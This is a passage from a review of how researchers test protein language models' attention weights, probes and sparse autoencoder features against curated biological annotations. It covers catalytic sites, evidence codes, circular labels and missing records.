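| Swiss-Prot | Reviewed protein sequences with annotated sites | 576,073 entries (November 2026) |
| TrEMBL | Unreviewed sequences with automatic annotations | 202,556,314 entries (January 2026) |
| M-CSA | Catalytic residues and reaction mechanisms | 992 enzymes (2023) |
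| PROSITE | Sequence patterns, profiles and annotation rules | 1,311 patterns, 1,403 profiles, 1,421 rules (June 2025) |
| InterPro | Family and site signatures from several databases | Matches in 560,452 Swiss-Prot entries |
| Pfam | Statistical models of protein families | Matches in 553,942 Swiss-Prot entries |
| Protein Data Bank | Experimentally determined structures | 241,692 structures (September 2025) |
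| ProteinGym | Deep mutational scans | More than 250 scans (2023) |

UniProt's main database consists of Swiss-Prot, which is reviewed, and TrEMBL, which is not. Swiss-Prot makes up about 0.3% of the total, according to UniProt's January release notes. Most interpretability studies use Swiss-Prot because it covers many kinds of site in one format.

M-CSA, the Mechanism and Catalytic Site Atlas, is much smaller and more specialised. Buton, Coste and Le Cunff (2023), in *Predicting enzymatic function of protein sequences with attention*, used its catalytic residues as "gold labels" because curators had taken every annotation from research papers. The enzymes averaged 4.9 catalytic residues each, or 1.16% of all residues. Swiss-Prot entries with an active site list only 1.7 active-site residues on average, partly because M-CSA also includes supporting residues, such as the asparagine in subtilisin's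 oxyanion hole. A detector's score therefore depends on which database is used to test it.

M-CSA is also the usual choice when a test depends on reliable labels for particular residues. *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?* (2026) examines whether the scores that protein designers use can detect a damaged catalytic residue. This requires enzymes whose catalytic residues are known, so the study used 434 entries from M-CSA's July 2026 snapshot.

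PROSITE, InterPro and Pfam identify families and sites from sequence. *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites* (Sigrist, Cuche and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of signature. A pattern, like the one around the catalytic serine of trypsins, typically spans 10 to 20 residues. A profile assigns a score to each amino acid at each position of a whole domain, so it can detect relatives that have lost part of a pattern. Pfam's models resemble profiles, and InterPro combines the signatures of PROSITE, Pfam and other databases.

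Researchers can also apply signatures to sequences that are in no database and so have no annotations to look up. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, altered a model's activations to try to make it generate zinc fingers, then checked the resulting sequences with PROSITE and Pfam.

The Protein Data Bank supplies atomic coordinates, from which researchers compute contacts and secondary structure. Only 7% of Swiss-Prot entries link to an experimental structure, and those entries have ten structures each on average. One enzyme in the designed-enzyme study appeared under two structure codes in two of the datasets and had to be counted only once. AlphaFold structures are available for 97% of Swiss-Prot entries, but they are predictions, so a protein language model that matches contact labels computed from them has matched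 another model's output.

An entry in a second database is not always independent confirmation either. PROSITE was one of the founding databases of InterPro in 1999, and its rules are used in writing Swiss-Prot's annotations. This overlap affects benchmarks. *BioBlobs* (2025), a method for finding functional parts of proteins, was tested on active sites in 1,860 proteins from the VenusX benchmark, whose site labels come from InterPro, and on 883 enzymes from M-CSA. Success on the VenusX test may mean that the method has rediscovered family signatures, so the M-CSA result is better evidence about catalysis.

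### Mutation effects from deep mutational scanning

Mutagenesis experiments like those on subtilisin test a few residues at a time. Swiss-Prot's 111,836 mutagenesis records cover 22,208 proteins, or about five records per protein. Deep mutational scanning tests thousands of changes in one experiment. Researchers make a pool of genes that carry different substitutions, put them into cells and apply a condition under which cells with a working protein multiply faster. They then sequence the pool before and after this selection and compare each mutant with the original protein:

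score = ln[(mutant after ÷ mutant before) ÷ (original after ÷ original before)]

For example, if a mutant falls from 100 copies to 10 while the original rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the mutant's score is ln(0.1 ÷ 2), or about −3. A protein of 250 residues has 4,750 possible single substitutions, 19 at each position, and a thorough scan covers most of them. ProteinGym's scans together include millions of mutated sequences.

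These measurements come from the protein itself, whereas site annotations can be copied from a related protein. They also include harmless changes, while a residue with no annotation in Swiss-Prot may be either unimportant or unstudied.

A low score in a growth-based mutational scan has many possible causes. Replacing the catalytic serine disables catalysis, while forcing a bulky residue into the protein's core may unfold it, and both can stop the cells from growing. Unlike Carter and Wells's separate measurements of kcat and KM, a growth score combines all of a mutation's effects on growth. Researchers can partly separate the causes with a second scan that measures how much folded protein the cells contain. A mutation that destroys activity without changing the amount of folded protein is more likely to be at a functional site.

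### Evidence codes and the share of experimental labels

For all other labels, the first thing to check is the source. UniProt records the source of each annotation as a code from a shared list of evidence types, usually with a reference. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that users can trace this evidence to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm.

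In the entry for human trypsin-1, for example, the annotation of serine 200 consists of the feature type `ACT_SITE`, the position and the evidence. The table shows how the annotation's meaning would change with the evidence code.

| Evidence code | Typical reference | What it would mean for serine 200 |
|---|---|---|
| `ECO:0000269` | A publication | Researchers identified the residue by experiment |
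| `ECO:0000250` | Another UniProt entry | A curator copied the label from a similar protein |
| `ECO:0000255` | A rule such as PROSITE's PRU00274 | The sequence matched a family model, and a curator accepted the result |
| `ECO:0000305` | None, or a publication | A curator inferred the label from other information |

The position and the label are the same in all four cases, so a script that downloads active sites without their evidence codes cannot distinguish experimental labels from copied ones.

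Assigning site labels by rule is safer than copying them by family membership alone. Sigrist and colleagues explain that a PROSITE rule specifies the conditions that important residues must meet. For example, a rule that requires a histidine at position 57 would not assign a complete triad to haptoglobin, which lacks that histidine. But the rule checks only the sequence, so it cannot recognise a protein that is inactive for some other reason. Sigrist and colleagues also warn that profiles can detect distant relatives whose function has changed.

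UniProt's "protein existence" levels are easy to confuse with these codes. In Swiss-Prot, 21.2% of entries have evidence at the protein level, but this only means that experiments support the protein's existence, and the active-site labels in the same entry may all be copies.

The release statistics do not divide active sites by evidence code, so the experimental share has to be estimated. M-CSA has 992 enzymes with an average of 4.9 catalytic residues each. The total of about 4,900 residues is 2.7% of the number of active-site residues in Swiss-Prot, and the number of enzymes is 0.9% of the number of entries with an active site. Both estimates are rough, and they may be too low because M-CSA doesn't include every enzyme that chemists have studied. Only 22,208 Swiss-Prot entries have any mutagenesis record, so mutagenesis could support at most 21% of the entries with an active site.

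An older catalogue suggests a similar share. *The Catalytic Site Atlas 2.0* describes M-CSA's predecessor, whose curators had annotated 968 enzyme structures by hand. A program then compared their sequences with those of other proteins and added catalytic residues to 32,216 more structures. The curated structures were about 3% of the total. The experimental share in Swiss-Prot is probably a few percent, and researchers who need an exact figure for their own dataset can count the codes.

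### Labels copied from relatives

Copied labels are often correct. In *Predicting active site residue annotations in the Pfam database*, Mistry, Bateman and Finn (2007) found that experiments had identified the catalytic residues in fewer than 0.5% of the sequences in Pfam's enzyme families. They copied these labels to related sequences under strict rules, which produced 606,110 predicted active-site residues. They estimated that only 3% of the sequences they labelled were false positives.

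A copied label can be correct and still be a poor test for interpretability. Suppose chemists identify the catalytic serine of one protease, and curators copy the label to 99 relatives that have G-D-S-G-G at the same place. A feature that responds to G-D-S-G-G will match all 100 labels. For the 99 copied labels, the match is circular because it shows only that the feature detects the similarity the curators used. Such labels can still show that the annotation is decodable, but they are weak evidence that a unit carries anything beyond family resemblance.

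Glycosylation has the same problem. According to Sigrist and colleagues, Swiss-Prot's curators use PROSITE's N-glycosylation pattern to annotate asparagines in the extracellular regions of eukaryotic proteins. A feature that combined this pattern with signs that a protein leaves the cell would match those labels whether or not the asparagines carry sugars. The pattern has some experimental support. In interferon-β, an immune signalling protein, it correctly predicted the single site in the human version and all three in the mouse version.

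Software often predicts the labels for signal peptides and transmembrane segments, which makes testing a model against them circular. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* used UniProt's annotations for both and noted that those in unreviewed entries are predictions. A high score on such labels means that the model's output matches another predictor's, and both may contain the same mistakes.

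Settling a doubtful label can be circular too. To resolve the disputed catalytic positions of two enzymes, YrfG and ENV9, the same study aligned them with relatives whose active sites had experimental support, and measured distances between residues in predicted structures. These two checks are not independent, because the predicted structures also draw on related proteins. For one set of structures, the closest usable templates shared only 14% and 18% of their residues with the enzymes. An experiment on either enzyme would be stronger evidence than both checks together.

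Whole-protein labels have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues used a model's internal states to find proteins with the same fold or enzyme class, and noted that family labels spread by homology. Of the 2,378 proteins in one fold test, 2,243 had a relative with the same label and more than 50% sequence identity. A method could do well on nearly all of them by finding close relatives. Separating the training and test proteins only partly solves this problem if the labels themselves were copied between relatives.

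An experiment may later confirm a copied or predicted label. In 2022, PROSITE's curators built a profile for a short motif that helps to control genes. The profile matched IκBζ, a protein in which nobody had noticed the motif. The curators compared predicted and known structures, then added the motif to Swiss-Prot. An experiment confirmed the label about a year and a half later. The label was already correct before then, but a model that matched it would have agreed only with the profile's prediction.

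### Sites missing from the record

Databases also omit many real sites, and standard scoring counts it as an error when a detector marks one of them. Suppose a set of proteins has 100 real sites and Swiss-Prot records 80 of them. A perfect detector marks all 100, but when checked against Swiss-Prot it has 80 correct picks and 20 false positives, so its precision is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8. Its recall is 1, because it found all 80 recorded sites, and its F1 is 0.89.

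A flawed detector could get the same scores as the perfect detector by marking the 80 recorded sites and 20 ordinary residues. A detector that marked only the 80 recorded sites would have a precision of 1 and beat the perfect detector. This could easily happen if the recorded sites belonged to well-studied families and the missing ones did not, because a detector that recognised those families would then have an advantage. Recall is less vulnerable to missing records. If the omissions are random, a detector that finds half of all true sites will find about half of the recorded ones.

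For some labels, most of the real sites are unrecorded. Swiss-Prot takes helices and strands from experimental structures, and only 6% of its entries have a recorded helix. A perfect helix detector tested on random Swiss-Prot proteins would therefore have a measured precision of roughly 0.06, if helices were about equally common in the other proteins. Simon and Zou included helices and strands among their labels and drew 50,000 proteins at random from Swiss-Prot. Low scores on such labels are hard to interpret unless researchers leave out proteins without an experimental structure.

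Apparent errors can therefore point to gaps in the record. Simon and Zou used InterPro to confirm Nudix and peptidase S1 annotations that were missing from Swiss-Prot. Liu and colleagues searched for such gaps on a larger scale by applying their detectors to 300 human proteins with no functional-site annotations, and found possible sites in 231 of them. The detectors marked 1,121 cysteines as disulfide-bonded, and 594 of these had a possible partner within 6.5 Å in the predicted fold. They also predicted 154 glycosylation sites, of which 82 fitted the N-linked pattern.

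These results fall well short of experimental confirmation, because the first check relies on predicted structures and the N-linked pattern is common even where no sugar is attached. Nearly half of the predicted glycosylation sites did not fit the pattern, so they are unlikely to be ordinary N-linked sites that curators had missed. Researchers cannot assume that a false positive is a discovery just because the database is incomplete.

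One way to reduce the effect of missing labels is to compare residues only within proteins that have at least one recorded site of the relevant kind. Hinjos and Urcelay did this for 110 Swiss-Prot labels, mainly to prevent a unit from scoring well by responding to the protein as a whole rather than to the site. This restriction also excludes proteins that nobody has examined for the site, although a protein with one recorded site may have others that are unrecorded.

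Attempts to fix circular labels can make this problem worse. A researcher might keep only the active sites with the experimental evidence code `ECO:0000269` and treat every other residue as negative. If only 3% of the labelled sites had that code, the other 97% would be wrongly counted as negatives, and a perfect detector's precision would fall to 0.03. Removing the proteins with copied labels from the test, or excluding those positions from the score, avoids this.

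## Attention weights and probes compared with known sites

Each test compares the known sites with numbers from the model, one for each residue or pair of residues. These numbers can be attention weights, which the model already computes, or the outputs of a probe that researchers have to train.

### Scoring an attention head against a label

For each attention head, the weight from residue i to residue j sets how much information from j enters the embedding of i. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared these weights with biological labels by keeping only the weights above 0.3 and calculating

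share = (weights above 0.3 that land on the label) ÷ (all weights above 0.3)

An attention weight from residue i to residue j matches a label on pairs, such as a contact, if i and j are in contact. It matches a label on single residues, such as a binding site, if j has that label, whether or not i does. The weights from any one residue sum to one, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3.

The share of a head's high attention weights that fall on labelled residues or pairs means little without the background frequency, which is the proportion of all residues or pairs that carry the label. A head that placed its high weights at random would have a share close to the background frequency. If 4.8% of residues are in binding sites, a share of 48% is ten times the random level.

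The share is a form of precision, and it counts weights rather than residues. Suppose a protein has 250 residues, 12 of them in its binding site, and each of the 250 gives one weight above 0.3. If 120 of those weights go to the same binding-site residue and the other 130 go outside the site, the share is 48%, even though the head attends strongly to only one of the 12 residues. A high share shows that a head concentrates on labelled residues, but it doesn't measure how many of them the head misses.

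### Contacts and binding sites in five early models

Vig and colleagues applied this score to five transformers that predate ESM-2. They used random samples of 5,000 sequences, ignored attention to the special markers at the ends of a sequence, and left out heads with fewer than 100 high weights. None of the models had been trained on the labels. They defined contacts as pairs of amino acids within 8 Å of each other and at least six positions apart in the chain.

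| Model | Heads | Best head, contacts | Best head, binding sites | Average head, binding sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 44.7% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 55.7% | Over 50% | 19.8% |
| ProtBert | 480 | 58.5% | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 63.2% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 44.5% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| Background frequency | | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The results for contacts are more striking, at 34 to 49 times the background. Vig and colleagues suggest that residues in contact constrain each other, so attending to a hidden residue's contacts helps the model predict it. They suggest that binding sites help the model identify the protein's family, because these sites change little in evolution and their patterns are mostly restricted to particular families. If these heads attend to binding sites for that reason, the finding is weaker than it first appears.

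Some heads also concentrated on residues that carry a chemical modification, such as a phosphate group. One TapeBert head directed 64% of its high weights to modified residues, which make up only 0.8% of positions. It also directed nearly half of its high weights to binding sites. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some residues must carry both labels, and neither label alone describes what the head responds to.

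### Choosing one head out of hundreds

The best-head figures are the highest values among hundreds of heads, so some could be high by chance. To check this, Vig and colleagues tested each head's share against the background frequency, correcting for the number of heads, and compared the models with copies whose attention weights they had shuffled. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but the best heads are not typical. The average ProtBert head scored 16.0% on binding sites, about three times the background, and the average ProtXLNet head scored barely above the background. Even in ProtAlbert, only 22 of the 768 heads exceeded 50%.

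Researchers also repeat the search for every label, so 480 heads and a dozen labels give 5,760 comparisons, and some heads will match a label for incidental reasons. Vig and colleagues found heads that specialise in a single amino acid, such as proline or phenylalanine. A head that favoured cysteines would match disulfide bonds simply because those bonds link cysteines. Choosing the head on one set of proteins and scoring it on another removes chance matches, but a preference for cysteine would carry over to the second set, so the test also needs a residue-type baseline.

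### Importance scores and catalytic residues

Buton and colleagues averaged attention over all heads, which avoids having to choose one, when they tested importance scores against the catalytic residues in M-CSA. They had fine-tuned ProtBert-BFD on sequences from all of Swiss-Prot to predict the class of reaction an enzyme catalyses, so the model's attention may differ from that of the original language model. They did not use labels for catalytic residues in training.

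To score a residue, they averaged the attention maps of every head in every layer, then averaged the attention that the residue received from all positions. They compared this score with established methods for estimating how much each part of an input matters to a prediction. The measure was F-gain, which adjusts F1 for the rarity of positives:

F-gain = (F1 − π) ÷ ((1 − π) × F1)

Here π is the share of positives, which is 1.16% in M-CSA. On this scale, a detector that labels every residue positive scores 50%. The last column of the table gives the published values converted back to F1.

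| Method | What it uses | Best F-gain | Equivalent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | Attention received, all heads and layers | 96.05% | 0.23 |
| LIME | Simple model fitted to the effects of altering the input | 91.44% | 0.12 |
| Last-layer attention | Attention in the final layer | 85.62% | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of the prediction to each residue | 81.70% | 0.06 |
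| Attention rollout | Attention traced through successive layers | 76.77% | 0.05 |
| Shuffled scores | Chance | 69.85% | 0.04 |

Averaged attention clearly did best, but its F-gain of 96% makes it sound much more accurate than its F1 of 0.23 does. Its practical value is easier to judge from a separate calculation, in which Buton and colleagues picked the two highest-scoring residues in each enzyme. The average F1 was 0.35, compared with 0.19 for LIME. For an enzyme with five catalytic residues, one correct pick would give an F1 of 0.29 and two would give 0.57, so typically a little over one of the two picks was right.

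The averaging method was the best of 13 variants compared on the same M-CSA labels, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. However, most variants based on the attention a residue receives did well, while those based on the attention it gives to other residues did poorly, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular formula.

Individual enzymes also varied widely around the average. In seven of them, every catalytic residue ranked above every other residue. In one of the seven, an NAD synthetase, the two catalytic residues (glutamate 162 and aspartate 50) held the top two ranks, and four of the other residues in the top ten belonged to binding sites. The worst case was an aldehyde dehydrogenase of 907 residues. Its only catalytic residue, glutamate 869, ranked 887th, giving an AUROC of about 0.02, though two cysteines from binding sites were in the top ten. High attention scores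 seem to have fallen on functionally important regions in both enzymes, but the highest scores fell on the catalytic residues only in the NAD synthetase.

### High-attention sites in human proteins

Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025), in *Paying attention to attention*, looked for similar sites in ESM-2 without training it on enzymes. They ran the 650-million-parameter version on 20,085 human proteins and processed the attention maps as follows:

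1. Average the heads within each layer.
2. Add up the attention that each residue receives, and divide by the highest total in that layer.
3. Sort the residues by this value and fit two connected straight lines to the curve, one for the steep drop at the start and one for the flat remainder.
4. Choose the layer in which the angle between the lines is closest to 90 degrees, and call the residues before the bend high-attention sites.

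More than half of the proteins reached this point at layer 10 of 33, and 90% had between one and nine high-attention sites. Nayar and colleagues then measured the distance in the folded protein from these sites to the nearest active site recorded in UniProt, for 5,594 proteins. Of the high-attention sites, 40.9% were within 8 Å of an active site and 17.9% were within 4 Å, compared with 3.83% and 0.85% of randomly chosen residues.

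The enrichment is large, but being near a catalytic residue is a loose criterion. Adjacent residues in a protein chain are about 3.8 Å apart by the measure Nayar and colleagues used, so even the 4 Å group can include residues next to the catalytic one. When a protein had several sites, they used the closest pair, which makes short distances more likely.

In human trypsin-1, for example, the high-attention sites are residues 59, 142 and 200. Residue 200 is the catalytic serine. Residue 59 is the valine that begins PROSITE's histidine pattern, four places before the catalytic histidine at 63. Residue 142 comes just before a glycine-tryptophan-glycine sequence that helps shape the substrate pocket. None of the sites is near aspartate 107, the third member of the catalytic triad, in the sequence. The method's precision and recall for detecting the triad are therefore both one-third, even though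 all three sites are plausibly connected to the enzyme's function.

Nayar and colleagues found nearly the same high-attention sites in the other human members of the trypsin family, and again when they checked that family with a second language model. Attention at these sites also separated protein families better than averaged embeddings did. They conclude that the sites are early detectors of function, but their evidence supports family recognition more directly. If the model uses a few positions to recognise a trypsin, the catalytic serine is an obvious candidate, because nearly every working trypsin has it in the same short sequence.

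Nayar and colleagues argue that conservation alone does not explain the result, because 56.5% of the sites were at positions where no more than half of the family shared the same residue. But they sorted the human proteins into 7,289 families, so the average family has fewer than three proteins, which is too few to measure conservation well.

### Attention layers trained for another task

Models that predict how proteins interact with other molecules often have their own attention layers, and these layers do not always give binding sites more weight. McNutt, Adduri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Structure Aware Virtual Screening to Billions of Molecules with SPRINT*, describe a system for finding molecules that might bind a given protein. It passes the protein through a language model, then uses an added attention layer to combine the residue embeddings into one vector. They trained this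 layer on known pairs of molecules and proteins and kept the language model fixed.

In 109 structures of proteins with a bound molecule, all but one of the heads in the ProtBert version gave less attention to binding residues than to others. These heads belong to the layer trained on top of ProtBert, so the result doesn't contradict the 50.7% in the first table, which is for heads inside ProtBert. When McNutt and colleagues switched to SaProt, a language model that also receives information about the protein's structure, the number of heads that gave more attention to binding residues than to others rose. But the versions that were best at finding active molecules had sparse attention focused far from the binding site.

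Protein kinases, a large family of enzymes that attach phosphate groups, suggest why a model can predict binding well even when its attention does not mark the binding site. McNutt and colleagues compared the attention with an alignment of 497 human kinase domains and reported that it fell on variable residues, which could identify the exact protein. Training rewarded the model for correct predictions about each protein, and recognising the protein was apparently enough to make them.

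Including the substrate in the input may help identify binding sites. In *Language models can identify enzymatic binding sites in protein sequences*, Nana Teukam, Kwate Dassi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written chemical reactions and the sequences of the enzymes that catalyse them. They then selected parts of the enzyme by a vote, in which each substrate atom counted towards the parts with which it shared the most attention. Across 777 structures, the selected parts covered 52.13% of the binding site. This figure is a form of recall, so it has to be read alongside the false-positive rate. The method also divides the enzyme into fragments of about three residues and cannot choose between the residues in a fragment.

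### Attention as an explanation

One reason to read attention as an explanation is that only attention moves information between positions. If a model's prediction at one position depends on a catalytic serine elsewhere in the chain, information about the serine must have passed through an attention head. The weights also exist before anyone compares them with biological labels, so they are not fitted to those labels.

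A large attention weight does not establish a large effect. A head multiplies the weight by a vector computed from the other residue and adds the result to the embedding. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026), in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, stress that the vector's size also matters, so a high weight on a short vector contributes little. Later layers may also not use what a head has added, or may cancel it.

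It is also uncertain which residue a high weight refers to, because by layer 10 each embedding already contains information from other residues. The high weight on residue 59 of trypsin might reflect information about the histidine at 63, or it might be unrelated to it. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing by tracing weights back through the layers, but it matched catalytic residues far less well than the simple average did.

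Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain the predictions of text models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction, and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so finding alternative weights does not make the original ones meaningless. Vig and colleagues cite both papers and call their own analyses "purely associative".

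The objection does not rule out the more modest claim that attention correlates with catalytic sites. If it does, a biochemist can use it to shortlist residues to mutate, whatever role it plays in the model. Nayar and colleagues take roughly this position, describing their sites as an interpretable by-product and making no claim about the model's decisions.

In Buton and colleagues' comparison, integrated gradients, which measure how the prediction responds to each residue, matched the catalytic residues in M-CSA poorly. Integrated gradients may be a bad guide to what the classifier used, or the classifier may have relied mostly on other residues. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because M-CSA records the chemistry of enzymes rather than how a classifier makes its predictions.

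### Probes for single residues

A residue-level probe tests the embedding itself. In symbols, a linear probe calculates

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the residue's embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. To score trypsin, a researcher runs the whole sequence through the language model and applies the same weights to each residue's embedding in turn. The probe never sees the sequence. If it ranks serine 200 above the other serines, whatever distinguishes that serine must already be in its embedding.

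Liu and colleagues trained several probes, including the active-site probe, on the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, using 70 residues from each protein. They were mainly interested in ESMFold, which predicts a structure by passing ESM-2's embeddings through 48 further blocks, called the folding trunk. To find out what the trunk adds, they retrained each probe on the embedding together with a sparse summary of the trunk's internal state. For properties of residue pairs, the probe received both embeddings and their element-by-element product.

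| Property | Applies to | AUROC, ESM-2 alone | AUROC, with trunk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active site | Residue | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.006 |
| Metal binding | Residue | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.014 |
| Strand | Residue | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.008 |
| Ligand binding | Residue | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.001 |
| Burial | Residue | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Strand orientation | Pair | 0.873 | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| Contact | Pair | 0.636 | 0.954 | 0.318 |

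Extra inputs can change a score slightly even if they are useless. To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues shuffled the trunk's features between examples and found that the scores moved by up to 0.010. Only metal binding had a single-residue gain larger than this. Any gain for active sites was almost bound to be small because ESM-2 alone already scored close to 1. The result for burial, which measures how far a residue is from the protein's surface, is more informative because the score did not improve even though it had plenty of room to.

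Liu and colleagues also found that the signal for burial grows stronger with depth in the trunk, and inferred that the trunk computes it. But the table shows no gain, which suggests a simpler explanation: the trunk re-encodes information that ESM-2 already supplied. The sparse summary discards part of the trunk's state, so a small contribution could have gone unnoticed.

Despite the low score for contacts, ESM-2 does have information about them. A linear probe recovers little of it from the final embeddings, but it is available in the attention weights. Nayar and colleagues note that ESM-2's own contact predictions come from a regression on its attention maps. Vig and colleagues found a related difference in TapeBert, where information about contacts built up gradually in the embeddings but appeared in the attention weights only in the last one or two layers. A poor result from one method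 of extracting information is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

The result for active sites is strong evidence that they can be decoded from ESM-2's embeddings, but it doesn't show which information the probe uses. The 3-billion-parameter model represents each residue with 2,560 numbers, and the probe can be trained to combine any that help, including those that encode the kind of amino acid, its conservation or the protein's family. Holding out the test proteins still leaves their relatives in the training set. Because the probe's training fits a direction to the label, it also can't show that the model has a distinct unit for active sites, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

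### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks for text models, to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its own training. Each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. A probe that scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.60 on the control has a selectivity of 0.35. If it scored 0.93 on the control, the 0.95 would be much less impressive, because the probe could do almost as well by memorising.

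Copying this design directly to proteins would not work well. A text contains thousands of different words, but proteins have only twenty standard amino acids, which are easy to identify from an embedding. Even a very simple probe could memorise twenty labels and score almost perfectly on the control. Assigning a random label to each combination of three neighbouring residues would be more demanding, because there are 8,000 combinations. It would also be closer to the real risk with catalytic serines, that a probe memorises short sequences such as G-D-S-G-G.

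To control for residue identity, Liu and colleagues compared residues of the same amino-acid type within the same protein, which removes any advantage from recognising the type. This comparison measures how much of a score depends on the amino acid, whereas a control with random labels measures how much a probe can memorise, so a good result on one cannot replace the other.

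## Matching sparse autoencoder features to annotations

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so a feature that marks catalytic residues is better evidence that the language model has a distinct unit for them. But a dictionary has thousands of features and Swiss-Prot has hundreds of kinds of annotation, so researchers need a systematic way to match them. Simon and Zou devised one for InterPLM, and several later studies have used or adapted it.

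### The InterPLM procedure

Simon and Zou use the word "concept" for one kind of annotation in Swiss-Prot, such as "peptidase S1 domain", the domain of trypsin and its relatives. They matched features to concepts in six steps:

1. **Train the dictionaries.** They collected embeddings of 5 million proteins from each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2. For each layer they trained 20 autoencoders with different learning rates and sparsity penalties.
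2. **Scale the activations.** They found each feature's highest activation in 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and divided by it, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1.
3. **Turn activations into picks.** A feature marks a residue if its activation there is above a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
4. **Choose the concepts.** They divided the 50,000 proteins into a validation half and a test half. They kept the 433 concepts that had more than 10 separate instances, or covered more than 1,500 residues, in the validation half.
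5. **Search the validation half.** They calculated F1 for every feature with every concept and kept the best threshold for each pair. They also used a fifth of these proteins to choose the best of the 20 dictionaries for each layer.
6. **Confirm on the test half.** A feature matches a concept if its F1 is above 0.5 in both halves.

The chosen dictionaries lost little of the information the model needs for its predictions. Simon and Zou replaced a layer's embeddings with the ones each dictionary rebuilt, then scored the model's error on a scale where 0% matches the error with the embeddings set to zero and 100% matches the original model's error. All six dictionaries scored above 98%.

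The separate test half guards against chance matches in a search of about 22 million comparisons per layer (10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds). However, the preprint does not describe separating the halves by homology, so a feature that recognises a protein family can pass in both halves.

### Recall counted by domain

Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall because of features such as f/7653. (The number identifies the feature in the layer-4 dictionary.) It activates on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All the residues it marked in the 45 recombinase domains of the test set were correct, so its precision is 1. But a recombinase domain is hundreds of residues long, and the two marked positions give a recall of only 0.011. The ordinary F1 is

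2 × 1 × 0.011 ÷ (1 + 0.011) = 0.02

which is a poor score for a feature that found every recombinase without a single error. The modified score keeps precision as it was and counts recall by domain:

- precision = correctly marked residues ÷ all marked residues
- recall = domains with at least one correctly marked residue ÷ all domains

The feature hits every domain, so its recall and its F1 both rise to 1.

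This is a sensible way to test whether a feature responds to tyrosine recombinases, but it does not show that the feature represents the whole domain, and it gives no credit for marking more of the domain. High recall is also easy to reach when domains are long. A feature active on a random 1% of residues would hit at least one residue in about 91% of domains 240 residues long. Its F1 would still be low because few of the residues it marked would be in the right domain, so for long domains the score depends almost entirely on precision.

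The cut-off also allows low precision. If a feature hits every domain, its F1 exceeds 0.5 once its precision exceeds one-third, so nearly two of every three residues it marks can be wrong. Simon and Zou describe three features that all match the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which import iron compounds and other nutrients into bacteria. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins. If the third feature has perfect recall, its F1 of 0.611 implies a precision of 0.44, so more than half of the residues it marks would lie outside the domain.

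### Features, neurons and shuffled weights

For comparison, Simon and Zou applied the same procedure to the neurons of ESM-2 and to dictionaries trained on a scrambled copy of the model. The table gives the highest counts they report for any layer.

| Detector | Units per layer | Matched units | Matched concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, trained model | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons, trained model | 320 | 46 | 15 |
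| Features, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing 2,548 matched features with 46 matched neurons exaggerates the advantage of features, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The matched neurons are 14% of the neurons in a layer, while 2,548 would be 25% of the features. Even 25% may be too high, because Simon and Zou write elsewhere in the preprint that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features. In their methods section, they also describe counting feature–concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts counts twice.

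Counting matched concepts is a fairer comparison, because several features for the same concept count only once. Such duplication is common, with roughly 18 matched features for every matched concept. For example, three features in one group all respond to the binding site of protein kinases but peak at slightly different places in it. Counted by concept, the features still do far better, matching about a third of the 433 concepts compared with 3% for neurons.

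Some of the remaining gap may come from how Simon and Zou scored the neurons. They scaled each neuron's activations between its minimum and maximum and marked only residues above the threshold. This method would miss a neuron that signalled a domain with an unusually low value. The features do not have this problem because their activations cannot be negative.

Simon and Zou built the scrambled copy by shuffling the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, then trained new autoencoders on its embeddings. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept, although hundreds were strongly associated with a single amino-acid type. The scrambled network still receives a different input for each of the twenty amino acids, and evidently enough of that difference survives for an autoencoder to recover it. This control makes it very unlikely that the size of the dictionary or the search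 over thresholds produced the matches in the trained model.

The scrambled-network control also shows that recognising an amino acid is not enough to pass most of these tests. A feature that marked every cysteine would find all disulfide bonds, but its precision would be about 0.1 and its F1 only 0.18. The control is less informative about family and conservation, because a scrambled network has not learned them. A feature of the trained model could respond to either and still beat the control easily.

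All of these counts come from the 2024 preprint of InterPLM, which *Nature Methods* has since published. The number of matched features may differ between versions, so 2,548 is best attributed to the preprint. Another version of Simon and Zou's abstract mentions only "thousands" of features and "hundreds" of concepts. A review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for an analysis of ESM-2 that may be the same work, but using that number would not change the conclusion.

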